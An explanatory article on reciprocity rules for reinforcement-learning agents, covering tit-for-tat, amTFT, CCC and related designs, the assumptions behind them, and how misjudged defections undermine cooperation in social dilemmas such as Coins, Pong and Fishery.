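# Learned components inside hand-written reciprocity rules for AI agents

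## Tit-for-tat and what it needs outside simple games

A reciprocity rule makes an agent's cooperation depend on how its partner has behaved. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Social scientists and biologists have studied such rules for decades, mostly in games with two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". In the past ten years, researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error) have tried to apply the same rules in grid worlds and video games, where no move is labeled "cooperate" or "defect". An agent there must first learn what cooperating, defecting and punishing are. The resulting designs keep a short hand-written rule at the top level that decides when to cooperate and when to punish. The components below it are learned through training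 rather than written by hand.

Much of tit-for-tat's appeal is that anyone can understand it, largely because the game is simple.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating if the other player cooperates, or 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other player defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the standard argument for defecting, which is that it gives a player more points whatever the other player does. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

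Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games. Nicole Player's *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that fourteen experts took part and each match lasted 200 moves. It also reports that Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points, compared with the 600 that unbroken cooperation would have earned. Axelrod recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that tit-for-tat was also the simplest program submitted. It won again against a field of 62.

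Grim trigger, a harsher strategy than tit-for-tat, cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. A partner who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 points, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 3 a move as before. Cooperating on those two moves would have earned 6 points, so the partner loses one point by defecting. Against grim trigger, the same partner gets 5 points and then at most 1 a move, so with a hundred moves left it loses nearly two hundred points.

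Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties, which *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) restates as design principles for learning agents. Tit-for-tat is nice because it starts by cooperating, clear because it is easy to understand and adapt to, provocable because it retaliates, and forgiving because it cooperates again once its partner does. Grim trigger has all of these properties except forgiveness.

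Later work gives less support to the idea that these properties win tournaments. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a single match, so its victory depended on how Axelrod added up the points. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found that no single strategy did well everywhere. Niceness, provocability and generosity mostly still helped, but Axelrod's advice not to be too clever did not hold up, since several of the top performers were computer-trained strategies with inner structures far harder to read than tit-for-tat's.

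So clarity is probably not worth many points in a tournament. Axelrod, though, valued it in *The Evolution of Co-operation* (1984) because it lets the other player "adapt to your pattern of action". That benefit is small in a pool of programs written in advance, since only some of them adapt to their opponents.

### What the game supplies for free

Tit-for-tat needs a way to tell whether the partner cooperated on the last move, a way to cooperate and a way to punish. The Prisoner's Dilemma provides all three. Each move is already labelled as cooperation or defection, and a player cooperates or punishes by choosing one of those two moves. Applying the rule therefore takes no judgement, and a reader could work out every tit-for-tat move in a 200-move match by hand from the partner's moves alone.

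*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a game called Coins as a test. Two players, each with a colour, move around a five-by-five grid where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Each player therefore gains by stealing, but the pair does best if each collects only its own colour, because every stolen coin lowers their combined score by 1 point.

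In Coins, the available moves are up, down, left and right, and none of them is a defection in itself. A step to the left may be the last step in taking the other player's coin, a detour, or the start of a walk toward a coin that the player later leaves alone. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, a new coin appears only when the board is empty, so a player who refuses to pick up its own coin stalls the game for both players. The rules do not specify whether that is a defection.

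Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperativeness belongs to whole ways of acting, not to single actions. Labelling an agent then involves a lot of choice, as their game Gathering shows. Two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Firing earns nothing directly, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter. The researchers measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired. They counted an agent as cooperative below one threshold, as defecting above a second, higher one, and as neither in between. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that an agent's place on such a scale may drift over time. Eccles and colleagues doubt that pure cooperation and pure defection are well defined in general, which would make a rule that switches between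 exactly two ways of acting a simplification.

### The vocabulary of learned agents

Coins is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states (in Coins, the positions of the players and coins), a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each player at every step. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case with one state and two actions per player.

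A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In Coins, for example, a policy could be to walk toward the nearest coin of the agent's own colour and around all others.

A Q function estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, assuming both players then follow stated policies. Later rewards usually count for less. At the discount rate of 0.98 per step that Lerer and Peysakhovich used to train agents in Coins, a coin 35 steps away is worth about half a coin now. Suppose the red player stands beside a blue coin. Red's Q value for stepping onto the coin includes the 1 point it gets at once, which is missing from its Q value for stepping away. If both players would cooperate from then on, the difference is roughly what taking the coin is worth to red. Each player has its own Q function, and blue's includes the loss to blue when red takes the coin.

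Function approximation means fitting a formula with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, instead of using a table with one entry per state. Coins has only about thirty thousand arrangements of players and coin, and Lerer and Peysakhovich concede that something simpler than their network would have been enough. A game played from screen images has far too many states for any table, so the network has to generalize from the states it was trained on to new ones, where its outputs can be wrong.

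In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself or another learner of the same kind. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents this way in the game Coins. Agents that received only their own reward learned to take coins of every colour, while agents that received the sum of both rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour.

A rollout is a simulated continuation of the game. To find out what a theft was worth, an agent can copy the current board, let the partner take the coin in the copy, play on for a number of steps using trained policies, and add up the partner's points. It then does the same without the theft. The average difference over many copies estimates what a Q function would give. This takes more computing during play and requires a simulator of the game.

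Self-play does not reliably produce cooperation, and this is the main argument for writing the top-level rule by hand. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested self-play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma designed to favor cooperation, where each agent remembered the last pair of moves and the match began as if both had just cooperated. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs removed the advantage of defecting.

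### The Pong Player's Dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich's other test game is Pong with different scoring. A player who scores a point gets a reward of 1, and the other player loses 2. Each point leaves the pair worse off by 1, so they do best together if neither ever scores. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards hit the ball gently back and forth, while agents trained on their own reward play to win. The agents learn from raw screen images, so the network has to work out where the ball is.

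In both games the current screen also doesn't show how the partner behaved earlier, so an agent that sees only that screen cannot reciprocate. In simple games, tit-for-tat needs to remember only the partner's last move, but in Coins or Pong the designer has to decide what the agent should remember. Two methods from the same pair of researchers store different information. amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat) keeps a running estimate of what the partner has gained by departing from cooperation, and CCC (consequentialist conditional cooperation) tracks the agent's own rewards.

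### Three measures of a reciprocating agent

Lerer and Peysakhovich use three numbers to compare agents in these games. S₁(X, Y) is the average reward of an agent playing policy X against a partner playing policy Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's reward in the same match. C is the trained cooperative policy, and D is the trained defecting policy.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X): how well the agent does against a copy of itself.
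- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D): how much worse the agent does against a defector than another defector would. Zero is good; a large negative number means that defectors can exploit the agent.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D): how much better off a partner is for cooperating with the agent than for defecting on it. A positive number means that cooperation pays.

In Coins, two pure cooperators earn 68 points each, and amTFT earns 63 against itself. Against a defector, amTFT scores −14 and another defector would score 2. The difference is amTFT's Safety, −16, compared with −58 for a pure cooperator. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by defecting on it. The difference is amTFT's IncentC, 33, compared with −41 for a pure cooperator.

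The same measures can be worked out by hand for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 200 moves, which shows what they leave out.

| Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | −200 | −400 |
| Always defect | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | −1 | 396 |
| Grim trigger | 600 | −1 | 396 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger get the same scores. None of their partners ever defects once and then stops, so forgiveness makes no difference. Forgiveness starts to matter in SelfMatch when agents make mistakes, as trained agents do. No score measures clarity. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe amTFT as easy to explain, but did not test this with human readers. Scores are also hard to compare between papers. Eccles and colleagues rebuilt Coins for their own experiments, and for that reason chose not to compare their scores with amTFT's.

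### Three senses of "legible"

People who call a reciprocity rule legible may mean that a reader can follow the written rule, that a reader can understand each part the rule calls on, or that a partner can predict the agent from its behaviour. Axelrod had the last kind of clarity in mind. Tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma is legible in all three senses, so the distinction hardly matters there.

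Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers terms for the first two. He calls a model simulatable if a person could use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton was writing about models that make predictions and set aside agents that act, so his terms apply only loosely here. Tit-for-tat is fully simulatable. In an agent like amTFT, only the top-level rule is simulatable, and only if the reader accepts the outputs of the networks beneath it without checking them.

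Predictability can vary independently of both. The selfishly trained agent in Coins is a neural network with no written rule, and no one can tell from its weights why it turns left. But a partner who has watched it for a minute knows it will take every coin. Conversely, an agent with a short, published rule might misjudge its partner's moves, and its punishments would then look random to the partner even though they all followed the rule.

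Sources disagree about whether a rule can be readable when its parts are not understandable. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), any simulatable model is also decomposable, which would mean that a rule built on opaque parts was never fully readable. Lipton's example of a decomposable part leaves more room for such a rule. The example is a decision-tree node with a plain description, such as all patients with blood pressure above a certain level. "The partner has defected" is an equally plain description, and a top-level rule can contain it word for word. But a blood-pressure reading comes from an instrument that anyone can check, while the verdict on the partner comes from a network or from a simulation run with trained policies.

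Someone who reads the rule "cooperate until the partner defects, punish for a while, then cooperate again" learns that the agent starts by cooperating and that its punishments end, but not which of the partner's actions will trigger punishment or what the punishment will be. It is an open question whether a plainly worded rule is still legible when the meaning of "defects" depends on a component that the reader cannot inspect.

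## What the published algorithms write by hand and what they train

The published algorithms are themselves evidence on this question. Of these, amTFT stays closest to tit-for-tat.

### How amTFT works

Lerer and Peysakhovich train amTFT's punishing policy through self-play on each agent's own reward, and its cooperative policy through self-play on the sum of both agents' rewards. They don't give the agents examples of stealing or sharing.

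The sum of the players' points is also written by hand, and it defines what counts as "cooperating". An outcome of 60 points each has the same sum as one of 110 and 10, so training on the sum does not favor the even split. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, train CCC's two policies in the same way. They consider the sum a natural choice for symmetric games, but note that people also care about inequality and social norms.

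During play the agent keeps a debit, which starts at zero. At each step it does the following:

1. It works out which action, c, the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place.
2. It estimates what the partner gained by taking action a instead: d = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, c). Here s is the current state, and Q₂ is the partner's Q function on the assumption that both players cooperate from the next step on.
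3. It adds d to the debit.
4. While the debit is no higher than a threshold T, it plays the cooperative policy.
5. Once the debit passes T, it finds the smallest number of steps, k, for which punishment would cost the partner at least α times the debit. It plays the punishing policy for k steps, clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is close to tit-for-tat. With the tournament payoffs, a partner who defects on a cooperating agent gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), then loses 2 points for each move of mutual defection (1 instead of 3). So with α = 1, the agent punishes for one move and then cooperates again.

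The designer chooses T and α. The threshold T is needed because the estimates of Q₂ are never exact, so d is rarely zero even for a partner who cooperates. Since the debit is a running total, errors in one direction still add up, and at 0.01 a step they pass a threshold of 0.5 after about fifty steps. Setting α above 1 makes the partner lose more from a punishment than it gained, with some room for error.

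### A worked example for amTFT

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the blue player in Coins steps onto a red coin. Blue gets 1 point more than it would have by walking past, and little else changes for it, so the debit is about 1. If T is below 1 and α is 2, the punishment has to lower blue's score by about 2 points.

The length of the punishment depends on the punishing policy. In Coins, two cooperators earn 68 points each and two defectors earn 2 each, a difference of 66. Lerer and Peysakhovich report that training games averaged 500 steps but do not give the length of their test games. Over an assumed 500 steps, the difference is about 0.13 points a step, and the punishment lasts 16 steps. If training had gone less well and produced a punishing policy that reduced blue's score by only 0.05 points a step, the punishment would last 40 steps.

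Both agents follow the same written rule, with the same T and α. A reader of the rule knows that a thief will lose about twice what it gained from the theft, but not whether that means 16 steps or 40.

The calculation also leaves out discounting. If points count for 2% less with each step, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's training, the two punishments last 18 and 80 steps. Discounted losses of 0.05 points a step add up to at most 2.5 points, so with α = 3 no punishment would be long enough.

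The hand-written punishment rule is inconsistent in Lerer and Peysakhovich's pseudocode, which computes a punishment length from α times the accumulated debit but then sets the punishment counter from α times T. The difference is small if the debit passes T in small steps, but large after one big gain. If T is 0.25, the stolen coin raises the debit to 1, but α times T is only 0.5, so blue would lose only about half a point in punishment and still gain from stealing. Peysakhovich and Lerer's summary of amTFT has the agent punish until it has wiped out the partner's debit, which fits the calculation from the debit.

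### Rollouts in place of a learned Q function

A learned Q₂ is least reliable just after a theft, because the agents cooperate during training and rarely steal, so the network trains on few such states. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also use rollouts to estimate d. The agent can find k the same way, by comparing simulated punishments with simulated cooperation.

This removes one trained network from the judge, but the judge still relies on the trained policies. The cooperative policy chooses the action used as the standard of comparison, then plays both sides of every simulated game. If it plays badly after a theft, perhaps because it never encountered such a board in training, the simulated thief collects fewer points than a competent player would, and the agent underestimates what the theft was worth.

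The estimate of k has a similar weakness. The simulated punishments use the trained punishing policy to play the partner. A real partner may be better at reaching its own coins first. It would then lose less than in the simulation, and the punishment would be too short.

Rollouts make the judge's decisions easier to check, because a person can watch the simulated games and see whether the players behave sensibly. A Q network outputs a single number, with no comparable way to check it.

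### What the amTFT theorem assumes

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that against an idealised amTFT agent, a partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. They consider one departure from cooperation at a time. If the partner gains d by departing, it loses more than d through the punishment that follows. During the punishment, the partner can do no better than play the punishing policy too and wait for cooperation to resume.

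The idealised agent knows exactly how much every action is worth to its partner and how much loss each punishment causes, while a trained agent has only estimates of both. Rollout estimates become more accurate as the number of simulated games grows, but they converge to the values for two players who follow the trained policies, which may differ from the best cooperative and punishing policies.

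Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that cooperative policies are interchangeable, meaning that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. Whether this holds depends partly on the game, and training cannot make it true in a game where it is false. For example, *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) uses a grid game in which one player has to walk around the other to reach its goal. The player who walks around ends with 7 points and the one who waits ends with 9. The total is 16 either way, so both arrangements count as cooperative, but two players who each expect the other to walk around get in each other's way. Even in a game where cooperative policies are interchangeable, the trained ones may be less so, because the two cooperators' networks only approximate the best policies and may do so differently.

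The last assumption is that the punishing policies form an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by departing from them alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich require a stronger condition called π^D-dominance, where π^D is the punishing policy. However many steps the agent punishes for before cooperating, the partner's best reply must be to play the punishing policy for the same number of steps and then cooperate too. Self-play on each player's own reward pushes the policies toward meeting these conditions, since each agent keeps adjusting to the other. But it doesn't prove that they meet them, and each agent has adjusted only to the opponents it trained against.

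So training approximates all three assumptions, and the theorem does not say how far the guarantee weakens when the approximation is poor.

### How CCC works

A CCC agent cooperates while its total reward is above a threshold and plays the punishing policy while the total is below it, without evaluating individual actions.

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) for games in which the players cannot see each other. In their game Fishery, two players stand on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the pair does best if each leaves the young fish for the other. Neither player can see across the lake, so the only sign of a greedy partner is that few mature fish arrive. amTFT cannot be used here because it needs to know what the partner did.

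The written rule is even shorter than amTFT's, but almost everything in it depends on the threshold, which comes from simulated games between trained policies. At each step t the threshold is

T(t) = (1 − α) × R_CC(t) + α × R_CD(t)

R_CC(t) is a low percentile, q, of the agent's total reward by step t in simulated games between two cooperative policies. R_CD(t) is the agent's average total reward by step t in simulated games in which it cooperates and its partner plays the punishing policy. The α here measures leniency between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to amTFT's multiplier. In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer show a threshold with q at the 10th percentile and α at 0.05. They simulate 32 games of each kind in step with the real game, though they note that the agent could compute the thresholds once beforehand.

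Using a low percentile instead of the average allows for bad luck, different starting positions and a cooperative partner whose trained policy differs somewhat from the agent's own. Lowering q or raising α makes the agent less likely to see a defection that did not happen (a false positive) but more likely to miss one that did (a false negative).

### A worked example for CCC

Suppose that at some point in the game the 10th percentile of simulated cooperative totals is 90 points, and that a cooperator facing a defector has 40 points on average. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5, so an agent with 88 points cooperates and an agent with 87 punishes.

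Now suppose a second designer uses the same rule with the same q and α but trains less capable cooperators, whose 10th percentile is 70. The threshold is then 68.5. If a partner leaves the agent with 75 points, the first designer's agent punishes the partner and the second's cooperates. The standard of fair treatment therefore depends on how well the cooperators learned to play, and a partner could not tell from the written rule which standard applies.

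The quality of the trained defectors matters much less. Raising the payoff against a defector from 40 to 60 raises the threshold by only 1 point, since 95% of the weight is on the cooperative games. The decision therefore depends mostly on the three or four worst of the 32 simulated games, which determine the 10th percentile.

A partner can also exploit the leniency. If the average cooperative total in the example is 100, a partner can reduce the agent's total by 12 points and stay just above the threshold.

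The threshold also works only if the simulated game is like the real one. If the real lake holds fewer fish than the simulated one, the agent earns less and punishes a partner who has done nothing wrong. When an unknown factor scales both players' rewards, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two rewards with each other. An agent can do this only if it sees its partner's reward, which the basic form of CCC does not require.

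### What the CCC theorem assumes

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards settle in the long run at the level of full cooperation. They also prove that if the partner's play holds the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating.

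The first result holds because the agent's average reward settles above the threshold when its partner cooperates, so its total reward moves further and further ahead of the total needed to meet the threshold. Eventually the lead is so large that bad luck is very unlikely to erase it, and the agent cooperates from then on.

One assumption is that the game is ergodic in its rewards, meaning that the long-run average reward does not depend on where the game starts. A game in which greedy players could permanently empty a lake would violate this assumption. Training cannot change whether the assumption holds, because it is a property of the game. As with amTFT, interchangeable cooperative policies and a punishing pair in equilibrium are also needed, and training only approximates them.

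Peysakhovich and Lerer also assume that an agent that sometimes plays the punishing policy against a cooperator earns at least as much as one that always cooperates. In their counterexample, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching may end up in the middle with nothing. They add a second threshold to prevent this. The agent starts punishing when its reward falls below the lower threshold and stops only when its reward rises above the higher one, so it stays with each policy long enough for that policy to work.

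The theorem covers averages over unlimited time and an exact threshold. The percentile and the simulated games are additions for games of finite length, and the theorem does not cover them. It also does not protect the agent from a partner who wants to do harm and does not care about its own reward.

Under CCC, a partner who has driven the agent's total below the threshold can restore cooperation faster by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". Someone could work this out from the written rule alone, but how much extra reward is needed depends on the simulated games.

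The training method can determine whether agents learn a cooperative policy at all. In Fishery, methods that learn a value for each state failed to produce one. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect this is because an agent sees the same thing after eating a young fish as after letting it swim away, although the two outcomes are worth very different amounts to the pair. They succeeded with policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly according to the rewards of whole games.

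### Degrees of cooperation

amTFT and CCC switch between two ways of acting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, allow everything in between. They train one cooperative and one defecting policy by giving the two players' rewards different weights, and then blend them. With a blending weight w between 0 and 1, the agent takes each action with w times the cooperative policy's probability plus (1 − w) times the defecting policy's. They call w the cooperation degree.

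A third network, trained on games played by the two policies, estimates the partner's cooperation degree from recent screens. The agent does not see the partner's actions or rewards directly. The top-level rule moves the agent's own degree towards the estimate and adds a small extra amount, the reciprocation level, which lets two defecting agents move to cooperation together. With perfect estimates, a reciprocation level of 0.1 and immediate matching of the other's degree, both agents would go from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.2, and reach full cooperation after ten updates.

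The agent's reaction speed is also set by hand. In their version of Gathering, Wang and colleagues use a window of 50 screens and move the agent's level of cooperation 2% of the way towards the estimate at each step. If a partner switches from full cooperation to full defection, the agent has moved only about 64% of the way after 50 steps, even if the network's estimate changes at once. In their other game, where two players with different preferences collect an apple and a pear, they use the estimate without smoothing.

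Wang and colleagues caution that cooperation degrees only rank policies. A policy of degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one of degree 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. The top-level rule nevertheless averages degrees and adds to them as if they were distances, so "a little more cooperative than the partner" doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the agent's behavior. Blending policies can also fail, as in the room example, where a blend of walking left and walking right could leave an agent in the middle. This failure did not occur in their two games, where the players' combined reward rose as both became more cooperative.

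### A forerunner without trained policies

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combined the same layers a year before amTFT, to explain how people play small grid games. Their model has a cooperative and a competitive way of planning, a component that infers which of the two the partner is using, and a strategy for responding. For the strategy, they propose either tit-for-tat or learning from experience which way of planning earns more reward.

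The model instead calculates its policies from the known rules of the game. To plan cooperatively, a player computes a plan for an imagined single agent that controls both players and maximises a weighted sum of their points, then carries out its own half. To plan competitively, it maximises its own points, assuming the other player heads straight for its goal as if alone. The model learns during play, when a player adjusts the weights in the sum and picks up habits such as always passing on the same side.

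The judge is Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the partner's moves are under cooperative and competitive planning. In a social dilemma the evidence can be decisive, since only cooperative planning leads both players to their goals. But the result also depends heavily on β, a hand-set number that controls how reliably a planner picks the best action. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set it to 4. Suppose the partner chooses between two steps and takes the one that is better by 1 point for a competitive planner and worse by 1 point for a cooperative one. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives a 98% probability that the partner is competing. With β = 1, the probability would be 73%.

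Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the behavior of about fifty pairs of people in each game. It matched the pairs' cooperation rates more closely than versions with only one way of planning did. A patient person could follow all of its calculations, because the games are small and the rules are known. That is not possible with trained policies, but they can handle games like Pong, where the agent receives only screen images.

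### Other ways to divide the work

More recent work sometimes trains a different part of the agent. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn the top level, which is how often to use each of a set of simple strategies. Each strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it defected, so tit-for-tat is 1 and 0. A population that began with a random mixture of strategies moved through constant defection and tit-for-tat to a more generous version that sometimes forgives. It then cycled through strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%. Anyone can read each strategy in such a population, but they can't predict from a written rule which one an agent will use.

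*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments, includes a group for reciprocity that doesn't need a trained component to judge how cooperative a partner is. Agents remember a limited number of their partners' recent actions and compute a reciprocity signal from them by formula. Sanctions grow while a partner keeps defecting and shrink when it cooperates again. This suits games in which actions directly show how cooperative a partner is, but in Coins or Pong a list of recent moves would not be enough.

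The table sets out where the four main designs draw the line.

| Design | Written line | Trained parts | Hand-set numbers | Information assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Cooperate until the partner's estimated gains pass T, then punish until it has lost α times as much | Cooperative policy, punishing policy, and a Q function unless rollouts replace it | T, α; number and length of rollouts | Full state and partner's actions; partner's rewards in training; a simulator for rollouts |
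| CCC | Cooperate while own total reward is above the threshold, otherwise punish | Cooperative policy, punishing policy | q, α, number of simulated games | Own view and own rewards in play; partner's rewards in training; a simulator |
| Wang and colleagues | Match the partner's estimated cooperation degree and add a little | Cooperative policy, defecting policy, detection network | Reward weights, window length, smoothing factor, reciprocation level | Recent screens in play; both players' rewards in training |
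| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Infer the partner's way of planning, then respond, for example by tit-for-tat | None before play; weights and habits adjust during play | β, discount rate, starting weight, depth of reasoning about the other player | Full state, the rules of the game and both players' rewards |

All four algorithms need the partner's rewards at some stage, because each defines cooperation using a weighted sum of both players' rewards. CCC and the design by Wang and colleagues don't need them during play, but they still need them to train the cooperative policy.

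### What "simple to understand" covers

Lerer and Peysakhovich describe their agents' behavior as "simple to understand", and Peysakhovich and Lerer use the same words about CCC. The CCC paper makes this claim right after the theorem and before the section on training. At that point the cooperative policy, the punishing policy and the threshold are given, so the reader only has to understand the comparison of a total with the threshold. The amTFT paper's remark that the strategy is easy to explain also concerns the version with exact values.

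The claim seems fair for those idealised agents. "I cooperate as long as I am doing about as well as I should with a cooperative partner" completely describes CCC, except for how many points "about as well as I should" means. The trained agent gets that number from 64 simulated games between neural networks. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not test CCC with human readers either, so the claim rests on the written part being short.

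## Theory of reciprocity when defection is misjudged

The judge, the component that decides whether the partner has defected, is sometimes wrong. Game theorists worked out how such errors affect reciprocity decades before anyone trained a judge, but most of their results assume that errors are random and independent. A trained judge can make the same mistake every time the same situation occurs, and the standard remedy for random errors then fails.

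### Two tit-for-tat players who misread each other

Suppose two tit-for-tat players with the tournament payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) each misread the other's last move with probability e, taking cooperation for defection or the reverse. They start by cooperating. Each move gives two chances of an error, so with e = 1% the first error comes after about 50 moves on average.

The player who misread cooperation as defection then defects. On the next move the partner copies that defection while the first player copies the partner's cooperation, so the two take turns defecting. Each earns 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a move, until the next error. If a player then mistakes a defection for cooperation, mutual cooperation returns. If a player mistakes cooperation for a defection, both defect until another error.

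In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, because every change from one outcome to another is exactly as likely as the reverse change. For example, it takes one error to go from mutual cooperation to a mixed outcome and one error to go back. For any e above zero, the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a move, the same as for two players who choose each move by tossing a coin.

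Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked the comparison with a random player by simulating matches of 500 moves. The simulated noise flips a player's own move instead of the other player's reading of it, but this makes no difference for tit-for-tat because either error produces a defection after a cooperation.

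The error rate e determines how fast cooperation decays. After t moves, the probability that a given player cooperates is (1 + (1 − 2e)^t) / 2. At e = 1%, it falls from 100% toward 50% and reaches 75% after about 34 moves. In a match of 200 moves, where unbroken cooperation earns 600 points, each player earns about 580 on average at e = 0.1%, 493 at 1% and 454 at 10%. So strict tit-for-tat can work if the judge is very accurate and the match is short. A training game of Coins averages 500 steps, and amTFT judges its partner on every step where amTFT is cooperating.

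Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise also reduced cooperation by human players whose partner followed strict tit-for-tat.

### Repair by forgiveness

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, where the player sometimes cooperates after a defection. Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat* credits the best-known version to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 work.

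The payoffs limit how generous a player can be. A partner who defects once against a cooperating player gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the player retaliates. If the player forgives a third of defections, the partner's expected loss is also 2 points, so a single defection breaks even. If the player forgives more often than that, the partner gains by defecting occasionally.

Now let both players forgive a share g of the defections they perceive. Each cooperates with probability 1 − e(1 − g) after the other cooperated, and with probability e + (1 − e)g after the other defected. In the long run, the share of moves on which each cooperates is

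p = (e + (1 − e)g) / (e + (1 − e)g + e(1 − g))

If both players forgive a perceived defection with probability g = 1/3, they cooperate in 98% of rounds when the misjudgment rate e is 1%, and in 86% when it is 10%. Their average payoffs per round are 2.98 and 2.84, compared with 2.25 without forgiveness.

But errors lower the limit on generosity, because they make the player's responses to cooperation and defection more alike. At e = 10% and g = 1/3, a partner who always cooperates earns 2.80 points a move, while one who defects on every other move earns 2.97. For steady cooperation to earn at least as much, g must be no higher than (1 − 5e) / (3 − 5e), which is 32% at e = 1% and 20% at e = 10%. At e = 10%, two players who both use g = 20% cooperate on only 78% of moves. Once e passes 20%, even strict retaliation (g = 0) does not deter a partner who defects on every other move in this game.

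*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a similar limit for players who take turns, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. A stable cooperative player can forgive at most a share 1 − c/((1 − 2e)b) of defections. Such players exist only if e is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third when b = 3c.

Besides generosity, win-stay-lose-shift can also restore cooperation after a misjudged defection. It repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If one of two such players misreads a cooperation as a defection, it defects, the other shifts to defection, both do badly and both shift back, so cooperation resumes within three moves. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that this rule outperforms generous tit-for-tat but is vulnerable to players who always defect. amTFT is similar in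 that, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, it returns to cooperation after a punishment whatever the partner did during it, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate first.

### False positives and false negatives

A single error rate hides a difference between the two kinds of error. The table gives the long-run share of moves on which two players cooperate, starting from mutual cooperation, when their judges make one or both kinds of error. The last column gives how much a partner would gain per move by defecting against the forgiving player on every other move instead of always cooperating.

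| Judge's errors | Cooperation, strict tit-for-tat | Cooperation, forgiving a third | Gain from defecting every other move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in both directions | 50% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10% in both directions | 50% | 86% | 0.17 |
| 10% false positives only | 0% | 83% | 0.07 |
| 10% false negatives only | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

Strict tit-for-tat does worse than in Molander's result when the only errors are false positives, meaning that a judge reports a defection that did not happen. Two players then end in permanent mutual defection because no error leads them back to cooperation. False negatives do not harm two players who are already cooperating and only weaken the deterrent. Strict tit-for-tat can miss up to a third of defections before defecting every other move gives an opponent a higher payoff than cooperating.

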